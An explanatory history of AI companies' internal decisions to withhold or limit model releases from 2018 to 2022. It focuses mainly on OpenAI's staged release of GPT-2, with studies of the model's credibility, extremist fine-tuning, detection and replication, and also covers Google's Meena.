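# Internal vetoes on the release of AI models, 2018 to 2022

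## What a veto on release was, and what guided one before 2023

A release veto is a decision by people inside a company to withhold or limit a working AI model that others there wanted to release, on the grounds that it could cause harm. Between about 2018 and 2022, AI companies made several such decisions about models that write text, hold conversations or make pictures. The two best known were about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, at first published only in a reduced version in 2019, and Meena, a chatbot that Google described in a 2020 research paper but did not release to the public. No regulator ordered either decision. The first company policy that tied release to the results of named tests appeared in September 2023. Until then, staff decided case by case, with little written guidance.

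### Models, parameters and weights

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Irene Solaiman points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that a language model that can correct grammar and translate can also write spam and phishing messages. She adds that people keep discovering uses and misuses after a system is released, so its maker cannot check them all beforehand.

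Engineers build such a model by training a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. To train a language model, they feed it a great quantity of text from the internet and have it repeatedly guess the next word. After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the strength of the connections so that later guesses improve. Researchers call these strengths, which are stored as numbers, the model's parameters or weights. People tend to say "parameters" when they count them (the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion) and "weights" when they mean the numbers themselves, as a file that someone can copy.

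Anyone who has the weights file can run and alter the model without its maker's involvement, and the maker cannot recall the copies.

### The forms of release

In the late 2010s, AI researchers routinely shared nearly everything they made. Toby Shevlane describes this custom in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews. Researchers published a paper at a conference and put their code, and often the trained model, on a public site such as GitHub, so that other scientists could check the results and build on them. The custom did not specifically take account of risk to society. A laboratory that kept a model back was breaking with it, and its peers expected an explanation.

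The parts of a model can travel separately, and a company can withhold any one of them while it publishes the rest.

| What the company lets out | What outsiders can do | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Read how the makers built and tested the model, and try to build another | The model itself |
| Code | Repeat the training, if they have the data and the computing power | The finished weights |
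| Weights | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | Almost nothing |
| Demo | See chosen outputs, or try the model in a narrow setting | The choice of what people see |
| Hosted access | Send requests to the model on the maker's servers | The weights, the rules of use and the list of users |

Getting from the code to the trained weights is mostly a matter of money. Shevlane treats a trained model as the product of code, data and computing power. Another group that has the code and data can try to build a model of similar ability, called a replication, but for a large model the computing alone may take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more. Withholding the weights therefore delays replication, and the length of the delay depends on who else can pay for the computing.

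Hosted access lets a company monitor what customers do, limit how fast they use the model and cut off those who break the rules. But Solaiman also notes that outside researchers learn less from a model they can only query, and that the company keeps making decisions that affect everyone who uses it. Downloadable weights let researchers examine the model properly, but they let anyone weaken or remove its content filters.

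Companies mixed these forms. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full weights (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Companies could also vary the timing. In a staged release, a company publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and studies the effects of each before publishing the next. Under indefinite withholding, it keeps the model internal, with no date or published condition for release.

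A missing part is weak evidence of a veto. Solaiman lists privacy, consent and intellectual property as ordinary motives for withholding training data and test results, and competition and misuse as ordinary motives for withholding code and training details. Calling an omission a veto requires knowing more about the decision.

### Four tests for a veto

A decision counts as a release veto if it meets all of these conditions:

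1. The model works, in the sense that it already does what its builders meant it to do.
2. Someone inside the company wants it out.
3. Someone with the authority to decide refuses, or allows less than the others wanted.
4. Harm to users or to the public is among the reasons.

The last condition is deliberately worded loosely because a veto can have more than one motive. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google leaders turned down the Meena team's request for a limited release on grounds of safety and fairness. The article, which relies on current and former employees, also reports that executives worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising. Reputational risk is expected damage to a company's name or business. It differs from harm to the public, though one event can easily cause both. It also helps to separate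 a company's stated criteria, the reasons it gave in public at the time, from reasons that insiders reported years later.

The type of evidence for the second condition differs between cases. The Meena team asked for a release and was refused. At OpenAI, the inclination to release came at least partly from custom, since the laboratory published most of its research and holding something back meant departing from that default.

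To outsiders, several other situations look like a veto. A product may be unfinished, as when Google's researchers kept Meena secret for years while they tuned its replies. A company may withhold a trade secret because rivals would profit from it. The most likely example in Shevlane's thesis is JFT-300M, a collection of labelled images that Google's researchers used but did not share. A company may also delay a launch it still plans to make. In February 2023, Google said it was testing its chatbot Bard and aimed to release it widely within weeks.

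Blocking a research paper is different from vetoing a model's release. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics at Google, said the company fired her in late 2020 for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and then complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. The dispute was about the paper, and nobody involved was asking to release a model.

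The boundary between a veto and an unfinished product is the hardest of these to draw. A Google spokesman later told reporters that there is a wide gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. If that describes Meena, the case fails the first condition. But calling a chatbot unsafe for daily use is a judgement about harm, and Meena's builders thought it was ready for at least a restricted trial. On balance, the decision not to release Meena counts as a veto.

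Nobody can say how many such decisions there were. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 covers only publicised systems, and she notes that only a select group inside the developer knows that the most closed systems exist. The known cases are those that a company announced or former employees later described.

### What decision-makers had to go on

People deciding whether to release a model in 2019 or 2020 could draw on one notorious failure, one long report and two statements of company principles.

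The failure was Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released to the public on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that by Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for Tay's tweets. Users had goaded the program into offensive replies, including expressions of support for Adolf Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it. The episode worried some Google employees while Meena was in development. They learned from it that strangers would try to make a chatbot misbehave and could succeed within days, and that the maker would be held responsible. They still had no measure of how much better than Tay a chatbot had to be.

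*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February 2018, was based on a workshop held at Oxford the year before and the research that followed it. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and OpenAI. They dealt only with deliberate misuse, such as automated hacking, drone attacks and targeted propaganda, and left aside unintended harms such as bias. They argued that open research lets scientists build on one another's work but also gives attackers better tools. Computer security already has a custom for this problem: people who find a flaw in an important system keep it quiet until the developers have had a chance to fix it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether AI researchers might likewise sometimes withhold or delay a result for security reasons.

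Brundage and colleagues raised this as a question and left it open, saying they wanted to foster discussion "rather than propose a specific solution". They listed mechanisms for others to study. One was a risk assessment before publication, though they wondered whether that would be premature. Another was central access, in which customers use a capability through a provider without seeing its technical details, an arrangement close to what later became hosted access. A third was sharing some results only among organisations with good security and suitable ethical norms. OpenAI's announcement of the report, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), listed risk assessment and restricted sharing as "potential solutions" but also gave no rule for applying them.

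Two of the report's cautions still seem sound. It expressed doubt that limiting the spread of code could prevent misuse by itself, since some people would not comply and determined attackers could steal what they wanted. It also warned against citing misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who adopted new publication practices to explain their reasons publicly. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, were also named on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement a year later.

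OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of the laboratory's mission, dates from the same spring. Jack Clark (2018) described it as recently published when he testified to the US Congress for OpenAI on 18 April. In a passage about providing public goods, OpenAI wrote that it currently published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns". According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory publicly made that argument at the time. The forecast did not specify which concerns would count, how serious they had to be or who would decide, so OpenAI could have cited it equally well for holding back a model for a month or for ever.

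Google's AI Principles appeared on 7 June 2018, after employees had protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to identify possible drone targets. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", and they are certainly more detailed than the Charter. They set seven objectives, including social benefit, avoidance of unfair bias, testing for safety and accountability to people. They rule out some applications altogether, such as weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. For technologies with many uses, they give four factors to weigh:

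- the main purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt the technology to a harmful one
- whether the technology is unique or already generally available
- the scale of its effects
- whether Google is supplying a general tool or building something for a particular customer

This list told a reviewer what to consider when assessing a chatbot, but not when to refuse its release. The central rule is that Google will proceed where it believes "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". It doesn't explain how to measure benefits or risks, or how large a difference counts as substantial. On bias, Google conceded that telling fair from unfair "is not always simple". On safety, it promised to test in constrained environments "in appropriate cases", without naming a test or a passing mark. The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing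 AI aren't good enough* (2018), published the next day, dismissed the policy as broad and useless.

Loose principles constrain little when everyone wants to proceed, but they give anyone with the authority to refuse a release a respectable reason to do so. Google's principles worked this way. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the Meena chatbot, said leadership turned it down for falling short of the principles on safety and fairness. The team had no target score that would have reversed the decision. OpenAI had no test to apply either. A senior member of its staff told Shevlane that almost all release decisions there began with "a load of people in the organisation playing with something" they had built. Such trials can reveal real dangers, but they depend heavily on who takes part, and an outsider cannot repeat them. Some companies sent hard cases to a standing review panel, which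 settled who would decide but did not by itself set a threshold for release.

### The first formal frameworks

The documents that tried to guide vetoes on release came after 2022. Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024.

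Unlike the texts of 2018, these frameworks name dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describe levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's first version moved a model into a stricter class if it succeeded at half of a set of autonomy tasks. OpenAI's allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower on risk once safeguards were in place.

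The frameworks also address harm on a larger scale. Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes, such as those causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other safety work. It gave a large language model from 2018 as an example of a system that needed no special measures. OpenAI included persuasion among its risks, but it rated a model that could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece only "medium", which still permitted deployment. A company that applied the 2023 rules to GPT-2 or Meena would probably have found no grounds for a veto.

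## GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

OpenAI had no framework of this kind when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Its staff usually published their work, but the model wrote unusually coherent prose and they worried about what people would do with it. They released the smallest version that day and the largest nine months later. In between, they and a few outside research groups studied how convincing the model's text was, whether extremists could adapt the model, and how well software could detect its text.

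### The announcement

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of eight million web pages. A user typed an opening and the model continued it. In one sample that Shevlane reproduces, the opening described scientists discovering a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2's continuation introduced a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, but it also gave the unicorns four horns.

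OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen its published samples by hand. It estimated that about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. The model could do poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised collection of texts. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a review to fit a chosen star rating.

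The staff who wrote the announcement listed four malicious uses that they could foresee:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages

They argued that such models would make disinformation campaigns cheaper, but did not estimate by how much. OpenAI's final report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), acknowledged that the laboratory had been unsure how best to characterise the risk.

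OpenAI held back the training code and the dataset as well as the weights of the three larger versions. The licence for the small model asked people to use it "responsibly" and to label its output as machine-written. Shevlane knew of no attempt by OpenAI to enforce these requests.

In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement, and that stronger claim came from the press. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator* recalled a rush of stories on the day of the announcement about an AI so dangerous that nobody could release it. A late August headline in MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*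 (2019), suggests that the tone lasted.

OpenAI had invited this kind of coverage by emailing journalists about the decision. Its policy director, Jack Clark, explained the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on the day of the announcement, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He compared OpenAI to a lawnmower manufacturer that begins its publicity by saying its mower leaks a little oil. He said journalists thought the harms of technology got too little coverage, so a company that volunteered a harm of its own product might start a better discussion.

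### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The second column of the table gives the parameter counts from Solaiman and colleagues' final report. OpenAI's posts of February and May gave slightly lower figures for the same models, and both sets still circulate.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Early count | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
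| February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 24% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 52% | First version of the report, a model contract for research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 100% | Final report, a stronger detector |

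OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" only in May. In February it had said that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It set no date or condition for releasing the larger versions, so for those first months it was withholding them more or less indefinitely. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* also dates the announcement of a staged release to May, and MIT Technology Review described it as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

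OpenAI later described staged release as if it had been the plan from the start. In November, it wrote of continuing with its "original staged release plan". Some staff may have intended to release the larger models all along, but they had not said so publicly.

The May update also contained the nearest thing to stated criteria that OpenAI published during the episode. OpenAI said that in deciding to release the second size it had considered:

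- how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size
- how much human help the model needed
- how likely other groups were to build and publish something similar, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, along with experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe
- demonstrations such as the generator of Amazon reviews
- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
- the views of outside experts and of people whom the model might affect

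These are sensible questions, but OpenAI didn't rank them or say what answer would have led it to wait, and it said it remained uncertain about some of them. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full version. It also thought that many others could already train a system of similar ability, which is a reason to doubt the value of withholding even a harmful model.

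OpenAI needed better evidence before going further with the release. A senior staff member told Shevlane that in April a colleague had "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how little research they had to base good decisions on. In May OpenAI announced that it would share the two largest models with selected partners. Its later reports name Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some partners were social scientists. A member of the policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government.

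According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the contract, OpenAI's partners had to report on their research every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. This gave OpenAI some control over the evidence about its own model. It does not seem to have used that control to hide unfavourable results, since it printed Middlebury's as an appendix to its own report.

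### Who decided

The most detailed account of the decision inside OpenAI comes from Shevlane's interviews with staff, whom he identified by pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member, said that people at the laboratory experimented with GPT-2 during 2018, while it was still in development. He and others began asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Many people were worried and most were confused, himself included. Some told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November.

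The model kept improving as training continued. In December or January, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results in the company's chat, and his colleagues grew more alarmed. He told them which sample came from the first attempt and which from the next, so they would not suspect him of picking the best.

The decision was motivated partly by fear of misuse, but Cameron said it was also meant to be symbolic. He expected AI to advance quickly, and thought laboratories would be unprepared to restrict a dangerous model in five years unless they started changing their publishing habits while doing so still looked slightly ridiculous. "Robin", a colleague on the policy team, agreed that there was "some symbolism" in the decision.

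Google added to the pressure in January 2019, when its researchers published a post about a related system, Transformer-XL, and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that the subject was about to become public anyway and that they should try to frame it first. With Google close behind, withholding GPT-2 would gain less time, but announcing it early would give OpenAI more influence over how people discussed such models.

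The record from 2019 doesn't support the claim, widespread in 2026, that Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, made the decision alone. Seven people signed the February announcement: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI thanked others, including its co-founder Greg Brockman, for comments on drafts. On the day of the announcement, Brundage referred to "our decision" in the interview with 80,000 Hours, and Amanda Askell, also of OpenAI, said "we don't feel comfortable releasing the model". Shevlane concluded that the policy team played a leading role in the staged release.

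Amodei surely had influence. He had co-written the 2018 report on malicious use, and on his website he describes himself as OpenAI's former vice president of research, who led the development of GPT-2. Someone in that position could probably have blocked the plan or pushed it through. But he is not among the eight authors listed on the May update or the 15 on the final report, whose first four authors, in order of contribution, were Irene Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and Askell. Author lists are imperfect evidence of who held power, and the February announcement doesn't record who gave final approval. The evidence supports, at most, a group decision in which Amodei was one senior participant.

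OpenAI and Brundage, one of those participants, later disagreed about the motive. In 2025 the company wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution", as practice for a sudden leap to human-level AI. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) reported that the company blamed some of the excess caution on safety and policy staff who expected such a leap. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected.

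Interviews from the time mostly support Brundage's account over the company's. On the day of the announcement, he told 80,000 Hours that the view of AI as "not being a big deal until it suddenly is a huge deal" was out of date, and that evidence was growing for more gradual change. The company is right that the staff saw GPT-2 partly as practice, but Cameron wanted the practice because he expected rapid, continuing progress, which does not require a sudden leap.

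### How convincing the text was

To be useful to a propagandist, GPT-2 would have to produce text that people believe. Solaiman and colleagues describe two sets of surveys that Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran to test whether it did.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 the opening one or two paragraphs of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. They generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger sizes and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two largest models scored around 75%, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. One story by the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article.

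People discarded about four-fifths of the output, so the result reflects GPT-2 working with a human editor. A small propaganda office could realistically work this way, but an automated operation that posts thousands of messages unread would not.

Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read one story each. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total to a score out of 10.

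| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The gain from the smallest of these models to the middle one was statistically significant, but the gain from the middle one to the largest was not. Still, 19 of the largest model's 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

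Many readers noticed mistakes or missing sources but still called a story credible because it sounded plausible. One respondent, however, objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author was a machine.

OpenAI saw the small final gain as a reason to release the full model. The 774-million-parameter model was already public, so what mattered in November was how much more harm the full model could do. But judging each step only against the last can miss how a series of modest steps adds up to a large one. The study that found a significant jump between 355 million and 774 million parameters is dated October 2019, two months after OpenAI had released the larger of the two.

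The second study is also a limited measure of danger. The models generated every story from a single sentence about one foreign policy event, and the researchers tested the models one after another instead of side by side. They asked whether people found a story credible, which is different from whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Whether extremists could adapt it

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism tested how people could misuse fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of four collections they had assembled: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist magazines and books, and Marxist-Leninist works by authors such as Lenin and Mao.

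The researchers gave every copy the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and let it finish the passage. They fed the last sentence back in as a new opening three times, then joined the four pieces. Each copy produced about 50 of these texts and several dozen more without an opening. Since nobody has a reliable way to score ideology, the researchers used two indirect measures. They checked which words distinguished each copy's output, and whether a sorting program without information about the sources would separate the texts into four groups.

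The copies quickly picked up their sources' vocabulary, and the texts fell into fairly distinct groups. In one lapse, the white supremacist copy produced a tirade against Christianity before returning to its attacks on Islam, probably because one manifesto in its training set quotes arguments against Christianity to rebut them.

The Middlebury team's finding counted against release because it suggested that a group with a modest collection of texts and some technical skill could make its own propaganda generator. It didn't show that the propaganda would recruit anyone, because the team measured the texts' vocabulary and topics, not their persuasiveness. The team planned a survey to test whether readers, including experts on extremism, could tell the generated texts from real ones, but its October report came out before any survey results were available.

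### Whether software could detect it

If websites could reliably identify GPT-2's writing, they could remove it and the model would be less dangerous. OpenAI tested in-house whether detection was possible by training detectors on GPT-2 output and human text from the web. Half of the test passages were written by people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The first detector, published in May, classified passages using only the words and pairs of words they contained. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it was 88% accurate when tested on the smallest model but only 74% accurate on the largest. Its accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% when GPT-2 was limited to choosing each word from the 40 most likely candidates. That limit makes the text more predictable, but anyone running the model can remove it.

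For the November release, OpenAI built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector was about 95% accurate on the output of the full GPT-2. Its accuracy exceeded 90% on texts of roughly 70 English words or more but was lower on shorter texts, such as many social media posts. Accuracy also depended on the training data. Detectors trained on text generated with one method of choosing words sometimes did no better than guessing on text generated with another.

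Even a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if machine-written posts are rare. Say one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in every six flags would be mistaken. OpenAI judged the rate too low for a detector to work alone, and recommended adding human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address.

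Fine-tuning made detection harder still. The Middlebury group tested Grover, an existing detector built by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, on text from its four extremist models. Grover missed most of the machine-written texts but hardly ever mislabelled a human one. The group took some comfort in this, because if such a detector flags even one or two per cent of an account's posts, an investigator has good reason to suspect a machine. This helps to catch a persistent campaign, but not to stop a particular message.

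On the whole, the detection results were a reason for caution, especially because text from larger models was harder to detect. OpenAI still gave detection as a reason for publishing the full model, because researchers could use the weights to build and test better detectors. It also released its own detector, but conceded that people could use it to practise evading detection.

### Watching for misuse

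OpenAI also looked for signs that anyone was misusing the versions it had already released. It divided potential wrongdoers into three tiers:

- people with little skill or money, who might be ideologically driven or merely curious
- people with moderate programming ability, who could build something like a spam tool
- skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that governments sponsor

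OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues report finding people discussing misuse, and a few who said they planned it, but no direct misuse and nobody sharing clearly malicious code. This discussion had died down by mid-May. The participants showed little understanding of the technology, and OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted their interest.

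In the middle tier, programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to Discord, a chat service, and shared their code. These tools had harmless uses, but malicious groups organised on the same sites. OpenAI judged the immediate risk minimal because turning such a tool into a working disinformation system would take time. It worried more that somebody would eventually build a simple public website for generating text in bulk, which would let unskilled people do what only programmers could do in 2019.

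The monitoring could reveal almost nothing about the top tier, because professionals do not plan operations on open forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It considered these groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. The monitoring therefore gave OpenAI fair grounds to conclude that amateurs, the least dangerous group, posed a less immediate threat than it had feared, but little basis for a conclusion about states.

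During the delay, the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, so nobody could observe how people would misuse the largest one. OpenAI had to assume that the largest version would attract roughly the same users and uses. The credibility scores made this assumption reasonable for the last step, but it would have been a poor one for a model far more capable than its predecessor.

### The decision to release the full model

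OpenAI had said publicly that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of its releases and might delay them. It never said how many examples that would take or how serious they would have to be. No such examples appeared, and in November it published the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI also considered the benefits of release. Programmers were using GPT-2 to complete lines of code, Grammarly had tested it for correcting grammar, and other people had built games and poetry generators with it. OpenAI had also tested the models for bias, because its February statement had listed "biased" language among its concerns. Staff gave the two largest models the same openings and reviewed at least 100 continuations of each. Both models tended to portray criminals as male and to associate God with Christianity. Solaiman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models'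 gender, racial or religious biases, which made bias a weak argument for holding back only the larger one.

By then outsiders had copied GPT-2, and other groups had released language models larger than OpenAI's. OpenAI mentioned the larger models but said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. This fits what Clark told MIT Technology Review in August. If researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, he said, they would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create them.

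Some companies followed OpenAI's example, though not always because they shared its fear. Shevlane found that Hugging Face, a start-up that championed open publication, had trained its own version of GPT-2 and waited for OpenAI before releasing anything bigger. One of its staff told him that going first would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from it. AI21, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect but said that people overemphasised the risk of fake news. The chip-maker Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. Cameron attributed that choice to a wish to avoid bad publicity.

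Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and wrote of an "urgent need" for principled ways to make such decisions. They also admitted that before February they had not known whether other laboratories would produce a similar model, or how soon. Five years later, Clark compared the decision to a trade in the financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

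## The argument for withholding a model, premise by premise

OpenAI's staff never set out their case for withholding GPT-2 as a formal argument. Their supporters and critics in 2019 nevertheless kept returning to the same four claims:

1. The model makes some kind of harm cheaper.
2. Withholding it delays access for people who would do that harm.
3. Someone uses the delay to prepare.
4. The loss to research and to ordinary users is smaller than the gain.

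A veto is pointless if releasing the model would make nothing worse, or if anyone who wants the model can get it elsewhere. Preparation matters because a delay eventually ends, and without preparation the harm just happens later.

Two 2019 essays in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, show how people disagreed about releasing the full model. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and one of the magazine's editors, asked OpenAI to release it in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

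### Whether the model makes harm cheaper

People could produce fake text long before GPT-2. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) said that human writers still appeared to produce most online disinformation. Simple programs could also generate grammatical nonsense, and Zhang cited a postmodernist essay generator and Mathgen, which generates fake mathematics. He thought coherence was the difficult part and that GPT-2 had not mastered it. He argued that OpenAI's sample about English-speaking unicorns made the model look better than it was, because a nonsensical opening makes later nonsense harder to notice. In his view, none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

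Zelikman replied that many deceptions do not need several coherent paragraphs. He was most worried about astroturfing, which means faking popular support for a cause. When the US Federal Communications Commission was considering ending its net neutrality rules, it received many fake comments in favour. Almost all of them followed the same format, which exposed them as fake. People can write more varied comments, but they are slow and expensive. GPT-2 seemed likely to produce similar variety more cheaply, and a two-sentence comment leaves little room for contradictions.

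Zellers and colleagues tested longer texts with Grover, a model of the same design and size as the full GPT-2. They trained it on news articles so that it could write a story to match a given headline, date and publication. Three paid readers rated each of 100 articles from propaganda sites and 100 that Grover had written to the same specifications. Grover's articles scored an average of 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals. But its imitations of ordinary news scored lower than the originals, and its propaganda matched the given headline less closely than the human version did. The trust question was mainly about style, so Grover's higher score for propaganda may only reflect poor writing on the propaganda sites.

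More convincing text does not necessarily take less work to produce. In the first Cornell experiment on GPT-2, the researchers kept about one continuation in six. At that rate, the model saves labour only if a person can read and judge a draft in less than a sixth of the time it takes to write one. That is easily true for comments and product reviews, but it may not be for an article that has to argue a precise false claim, because the editor must repair drafts as well as choose among them.

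KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set aside the quality of GPT-2 itself and concluded that unlimited human-quality text on a chosen theme could be bad, even though people can already write such text themselves. That seems right, and it makes the claim about cost plausible for short, varied text in bulk, but nobody in the debate had measured the saving.

### How long GPT-2 stayed out of reach

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI had trained its previous model for a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would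 cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. Alternatively, someone could buy a machine for about $20,000 and wait ten months. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2 that spring. He explained in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that Google had lent him the computing power through a research programme. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. In June he announced that he would publish a full-size model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

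An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not persuade Leahy, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2. But he had come to think that researchers should be able to delay a release over safety concerns without someone else rushing ahead of them, and that this norm had to exist before anyone built a truly dangerous model.

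Leahy's copy also turned out to be poor. On a test that requires predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. In his *Addendum*, Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed differences in the training set-up. OpenAI had not published some details of its set-up, and withholding them probably slowed him down.

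Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded that summer. They published their model on 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2* said the two had no previous experience of language modelling. They built their own version of OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, then removing duplicates, Wikipedia pages, very short documents and text in other languages. To train the model, they adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. Google again supplied the computing, worth about $50,000. The students reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

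OpenAI withheld the full model for 264 days, from 14 February to 5 November. OpenGPT-2 appeared after 189 days, so for the last 75, more than a quarter of the total, anyone could download a model of the same size and roughly the same quality. Withholding the original offered little protection in that period, but it also hindered researchers less because they could use OpenGPT-2 too.

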